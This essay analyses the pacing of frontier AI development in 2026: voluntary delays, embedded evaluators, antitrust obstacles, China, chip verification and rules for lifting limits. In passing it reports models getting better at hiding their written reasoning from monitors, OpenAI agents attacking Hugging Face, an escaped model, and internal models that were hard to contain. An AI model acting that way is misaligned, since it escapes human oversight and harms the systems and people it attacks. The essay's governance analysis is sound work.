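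Yet Anthropic later voluntarily postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 employees are also moving to safety work.

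Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A fixed wait reduces the pace of development by a larger share as research speeds up. If each model needed 60 days to help produce the next, a 14-day wait would reduce the pace by about 19%. If AI cut those 60 days to 14, the same wait would halve the pace. The wait would allow at most 26 cycles a year, however fast the research became.

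These decisions show that companies can accept some delay despite competition. But the delays lasted days or weeks, and each company used the time to repair or strengthen its own systems, which it had some reason to do anyway. Slowing the whole industry for a year or more would require much larger sacrifices.

### What the companies propose

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier (Pachocki, 2026). He adds that he doesn't think greatly accelerating the research is the right choice for researchers collectively. This is the position of a player in the two-company game who races but would prefer that everyone pace.

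Pachocki is worried because OpenAI is losing its main way of checking models for hidden misbehavior, which is to monitor their written reasoning. Models now mix that reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, have become better at controlling it, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He accepts that defenders need stronger AI to protect against dangerous systems, and calls this the best argument for continuing quickly. But he thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

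He hopes voluntary slowdowns will spread until the industry has shared "safety bars", standards a company must meet before it continues. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He doesn't choose among these or propose a penalty, so for now the plan depends on companies slowing down at their own expense.

Amodei published his plan six days later. In the first step, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, so they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

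Only embedded evaluators have got far beyond a proposal. Anthropic promised them desks, badges and laptops, and by October six METR staff had access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has since made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

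Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the game, embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection, p, but do little to raise the cost, F. There is still some cost, since a critical report could drive away customers or serve as evidence in court, and California already fines developers that lie about following their safety plans. Karpf is right that this may not be enough to stop a company with a lot to gain, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the evaluators become inconvenient.

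The White House has endorsed similar voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

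In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. Such a law could add the missing penalties, depending on what Congress wrote into it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make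 this commitment.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That criticism is fair as long as nobody has set a limit. But Altman and Brockman also say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki had already reported that this ability was declining, so the first limit may be close by OpenAI's own criterion.

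| Proposal | Who would check | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's shared safety bars | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | Not specified |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | METR or similar groups | Possible public exposure |
| Amodei's limits among democracies | Embedded evaluators, with government support | Depends on future laws |
| Amodei's global coordination | Not settled | Not settled |
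| White House accord | Auditors and company boards | No penalty, because it is voluntary |
| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits | Not specified | Not specified |

### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Companies could try to set penalties themselves, by contract. In *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI describe how this might work. Testers would examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop working on it and the other developers would pause work on similar models. They would investigate the danger and resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

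American antitrust law makes it risky for competing AI companies to agree to a pause. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause could look like such an agreement. A company that pauses alone faces little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement. If each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's products.

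A court might not accept safety as a defense. Engineers once justified a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. Even so, a company that joined a pause would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. The firm commitments, verification and penalties that would make a pause hold would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

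Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers may struggle to show an agreement, since executives can hold the same opinion without making a deal. However, Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Because that promise depends on what competitors do, it is closer to an offer than a general statement that AI is moving too fast would be.

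Amodei wants the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

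Part of this disagreement comes from treating different activities as the same. Companies can share a method for detecting deception without limiting anyone's output, and official guidance might be enough to reassure them. An agreement on how fast to develop products threatens competition much more, because companies could use it to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Felstead's preferred solution for limiting pace is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds. This looks better than a waiver, because a company that obeyed the law would not be conspiring with anyone. A waiver would let companies write penalties into a contract, but the contract would not bind companies that refused to sign, as a law would.

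### China and the limits of American law

An American law could not bind developers in China. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, though these are some months behind the best American systems. If American companies held back, customers anywhere could switch to a Chinese model and run it on their own computers, and no later agreement could recall the copies.

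China's government has shown interest in international rules. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but emphasised cooperation and wider access to AI more than slowing its development. In 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop either government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit what anyone builds.

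The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that a pause would fail because rival governments would not trust each other to keep it. It favours measures that benefit each country whatever the other does, including crisis hotlines and a rule that people must authorise any use of lethal force. Hotlines fit this description well, but the rule on lethal force fits it less well because a country whose weapons need human approval could lose to one whose weapons don't.

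According to the article, export controls are also unlikely to hold China back. Within a year of the United States restricting sales of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. This shows that controls can push a country to develop its own industry, but not that China can make AI chips in the numbers that frontier training requires, which is much harder than supplying a phone. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement. Mowshowitz supports three bills that would tighten them, including the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported chips.

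Some proposals would bring the United States and China into one agreement. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway self-improvement. Rodriguez and Cox explain that superintelligence would then arrive in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a similar call for a "verified slowdown," in which companies in several countries would scale up slowly. The Toda Peace Institute wants a United Nations process on verification because it thinks a coalition of democracies can't manage a global danger alone.

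The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants far stricter limits. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It would also restrict research on algorithms and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the training limit, but a hundred hidden clusters of that size working together without delays could reach it in 18 days. Inspectors would therefore have to track groups of chips small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

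### What could inspectors verify?

Large training runs are easier to find. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a cluster of 50,000 needs 70 megawatts, enough to power tens of thousands of homes. Satellites can spot the buildings and their cooling systems, and intelligence agencies can look for the power supply. Manufacturers' records can show where the chips went, although they would miss smuggled chips.

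Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they are working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors could repeat short parts of the training to see whether they got the recorded weights. They wouldn't need to check every chip. If a company secretly used 5% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 60 chips at random would find at least one used for that run about 95% of the time.

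In the two-company game, p would be that 95% for a declared data centre, provided the chips' records were genuine. The overall figure would be lower, because a government could also build a secret site. Inspectors would have even more trouble checking research on algorithms, which may leave little trace outside researchers' notes and conversations. Governments would also worry that inspectors might steal model weights or military secrets. So a limit on very large training runs looks much easier to verify than a ban on AI research by AI, even though that research may need limiting most.

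A country that broke the agreement would also have to face a real penalty. No court can fine China or the United States enough to matter, so other countries would have to punish the violator by cutting off its access to chips, imposing trade sanctions or returning to racing. They would also have to detect violations quickly. If AI research was moving fast and a violation took a year to discover, the cheating country might already be too far ahead to punish.

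### Would pacing hand the lead to China?

The best argument against American pacing is that China might not reciprocate. The United States would then have slowed the companies it can supervise, while a rival government gained the most powerful technology and perhaps took fewer precautions. On this view, the world would get the same dangerous systems slightly later, from developers Americans have less influence over.

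How soon this could happen depends on the size of the lead. If Chinese developers were six months behind and moving at the same speed, and American companies then halved their pace, China would catch up in a year. If export controls also held Chinese developers to three-quarters of their current speed, catching up would take two years. The lead would last longer still if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because the slowdown would leave them fewer to copy. It would disappear much sooner if spies stole the weights of the best American models, so Anthropic's decision to delay training to improve security may protect the lead more than it shortens it.

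Pacing also doesn't have to mean halving today's speed. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the safety advocate Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. If American companies only avoided further acceleration, and China couldn't accelerate either, the gap between them would stay the same. The risk is that Chinese developers would accelerate once their models were good enough to do AI research.

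Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. China also has its own reason for caution, since its government would be no safer than America's from a system that escaped its developers' control. But that may not be enough to slow China down if its leaders think the danger is small or that their engineers can handle it. With a six-month lead, American companies could develop AI at half speed for a year or two at most before they had to either speed up again or let China overtake them. Negotiators would have to use that time to get China to slow down too.

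## Who should set the limits, and when should they be lifted?

If American and Chinese negotiators agreed on a limit in the next year or two, they would have to set it without knowing what future AI will do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that every new technology raises this problem. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma.

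Langdon Winner made a similar point the same year. In a passage Leach quotes, he wrote that "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technology. One of his examples is a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. It let large farms pick tomatoes cheaply with few workers, and the industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine had already spread by the time a group representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on it.

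Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended making choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A temporary limit on AI can be such a choice because people can lift it later, whereas nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights.

### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose a new AI system has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing damage worth 300. Nobody can withdraw it after release. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average.

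A one-year limit might reduce the benefits by 5 but give testers time to find out whether the system is dangerous. If they are always right, society releases the system only if it is harmless, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 95, or 76. Much less reliable testing would still be enough to justify waiting. If testers recognise a dangerous system with probability q and never reject a harmless one, waiting is worth 16 + 60q, which is more than 20 when q is above about 7%.

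Waiting is a mistake if nobody learns anything during the year, because they then face the same decision with fewer benefits left. It is also a mistake if people can easily undo a release. If they could withdraw a dangerous system after damage of only 10, immediate release would be worth 78, slightly more than waiting for perfect tests.

Waiting to impose a limit has its own cost, because AI keeps getting cheaper and a later limit would have to bind more people.

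### Who could decide?

People's views on who should set the limits tend to follow their views of the danger. *The Stories We Govern By* describes prominent thinkers who fear extinction from AI as favouring control by experts. Marc Andreessen trusts markets and sees regulators as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harms AI already causes, wants affected communities to take the lead and to be free to refuse a system altogether.

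All these groups would need information that is mostly inside the companies, where people have less reason than outsiders to use it impartially.

| Decider | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | The most, including about unreleased models | Large, because they profit from continuing | Hours or days | To shareholders, and to courts after harm |
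| Expert evaluators | Whatever companies let them see | Moderate, because they need continued access | Weeks | Mostly through their reputation |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand and their staff can understand | Pressure from industry and politicians | Months, or days in an emergency | To elected officials and courts |
| Legislatures | Mostly what witnesses and staff tell them | Donors and local employers | Often years | To voters |
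| Courts | The evidence that the parties present | Usually small | Often years, or days for an urgent order | Through appeals |

Companies are best placed to act quickly, but they also have the most to lose by doing so. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A safety decision that reduced this valuation by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion.

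The Center for AI Safety led a protest the day before the sale. More than 1,000 people have signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The signers include Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist, and a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. They can agree that Anthropic shouldn't be trusted with this power but would struggle to agree on who should have it, and the statement doesn't propose anyone.

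According to the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, even a company with better motives would face the same race, in which loosening safety commitments encourages further loosening.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release, but they rely on a company's staff to explain what they are examining. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

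The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

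OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if its account is accurate, other employees may now tell evaluators less, because they can't be sure what the company will consider sensitive. A law could reduce this problem by protecting anything staff tell an approved evaluator, while requiring the evaluator to keep trade secrets confidential.

Legislators and regulators don't own AI companies, but they often learn about AI from them. Leach counted 21 witnesses at the Senate's six hearings on AI oversight and found that they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She also cites earlier research that found technology executives promoted the same narrow idea of privacy at more than fifteen hearings of one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance often incorporated the industry's practices. Legislators' great advantage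 is that voters can replace them, as they did in November 2026, when Democrats won back control of Congress.

### Two lawsuits in one week

Courts are more independent, but they can act only on the cases that people bring. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he claims that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In the suit, Bonta calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public as a whole.

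Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, such as computer systems. California generally lets private groups bring such claims only if they have lost money or property, which is probably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work.

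EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop each company they sued from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of the suit. They also want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research towards more capable ones.

California's case is better suited to a court than the nonprofits' case. A judge can examine what OpenAI knew before its agents attacked Hugging Face and what precautions it took. The nonprofits are asking a judge to make policy for most of an industry, starting with a definition of "more capable", which the companies themselves can't agree on.

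A freeze at each company's current level would also preserve the leaders' advantage over the other defendants, and developers outside the case could continue. But even if the nonprofits lose, the suit could be useful if it gets far enough for them to demand internal documents and question executives under oath. That would give the public information it now gets only when a company chooses to publish it.

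### What do people want?

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

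That question is about speed, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want anything from safety tests to a ban. A larger share, about eight in ten, considered the general aim of keeping AI under human control extremely or very important for the government, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Because people could call all of these important, the answers don't show what they would give up for human control.

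Support for limits falls when a question mentions stopping AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, offered stricter choices. In it, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. The second result concerns only systems that surpass people, and many respondents probably want today's AI to keep improving.

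AI researchers were more divided when AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. It asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 38% chose a faster one and 27% chose the current one. These answers are three years old and predate the Hugging Face attack. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* gave their views more recently, but they chose to sign, so their views can't be taken as typical of researchers.

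The public wants AI development to slow down but doesn't much trust the people who could slow it. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Labow also found that only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. The public might trust an independent regulator more, but the survey had no question about one.

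### How should a limit end?

Whoever sets a limit also has to decide what would end it. The simplest rule is a fixed period, such as the six months in the 2023 letter. Companies can plan around the end date, and nobody has to prove that AI has become safe. But the limit then ends whether or not anyone has used the time well. If officials keep extending it, it can also become the permanent pause that Bostrom warned of.

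A safety milestone ties the end of a limit to its purpose: developers could resume, for example, once they had a reliable way to detect deception by their models. But the limit might never end if the milestone becomes harder to reach as models improve. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) quotes a researcher as saying that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safety methods.

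The opposite danger is that a company under pressure announces that it has reached the milestone before it has. OpenAI decided for itself when its September pause began and ended. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. An outside body could certify the milestone instead, using a test written before the limit begins.

A limit could also lapse unless a legislature or regulator renews it. This makes somebody reconsider the evidence regularly, but whether the limit survives may depend more on political deadlock than on the evidence. Suppose a divided Congress has a 30% chance of passing any law on AI in a given year. A limit that needs renewal that year has at most a 30% chance of surviving, while one that stays until Congress repeals it has at least a 70% chance. Renewal can also become routine. President Carter declared a national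 emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

The strictest rule is proof of safety before proceeding, which puts the burden on the developer. How hard this is depends on the kind of failure. If a system's failures are independent, a developer who runs it n times without a failure can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about:

3 / n

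Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. This works for a coding error that people can safely cause in a test, but not for an attempt to take over a data centre, because a model may behave differently once it has a real opportunity. If officials insisted on strict proof, the ban would probably never end. If they required only a good argument, such as a safety case, a government afraid of losing to China could accept a poor one.

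Any rule for lifting limits risks lifting them too early or too late, so the choice should depend on which mistake would be harder to correct. Temporary approval makes sense for an AI tutor that schools can stop using. For a model that could copy itself to other computers, it is safer to keep the limit until an independent body agrees to lift it. To stop that body from delaying indefinitely, the law could require it to publish its reasons at fixed intervals and could also let developers appeal to a court.

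### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people at AI companies are considering limiting only the public release of models. Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. In tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Staff disagree about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

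An internal-only rule would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a model that escapes, as the Hugging Face attack showed. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed to its recent delay in pretraining. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

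Neither reply rules out companies keeping their best models for internal use, which could give a few companies enormous power. Outsiders might see the results of the models' work but couldn't use the models themselves. The companies could also use them to build still better ones. If internal models are six months ahead of public ones and progress doubles in speed, the same six-month lead will represent a year of progress at the old pace.

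The French company Mistral raised a similar concern in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), warning of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else." Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so it benefits if customers share this worry. But publishing the weights of a model that its developer can't control would be a dangerous way to spread power.

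Secrecy also makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. The public normally learns about a technology by using it, but here the companies would come to depend on systems that almost nobody else had seen. Officials would then be trying to regulate unfamiliar systems that the industry could no longer easily give up.

Some insiders favour a compromise in which companies keep the models internal but use them to make products for business, science and mathematics. This would share more of the benefits, but the companies would still choose who receives them. A legislature could take away part of that choice by requiring companies to tell a regulator when they start using a model internally, apply the same safety standard to their own staff as to customers, and offer supervised access to hospitals, universities and people who defend computer networks.
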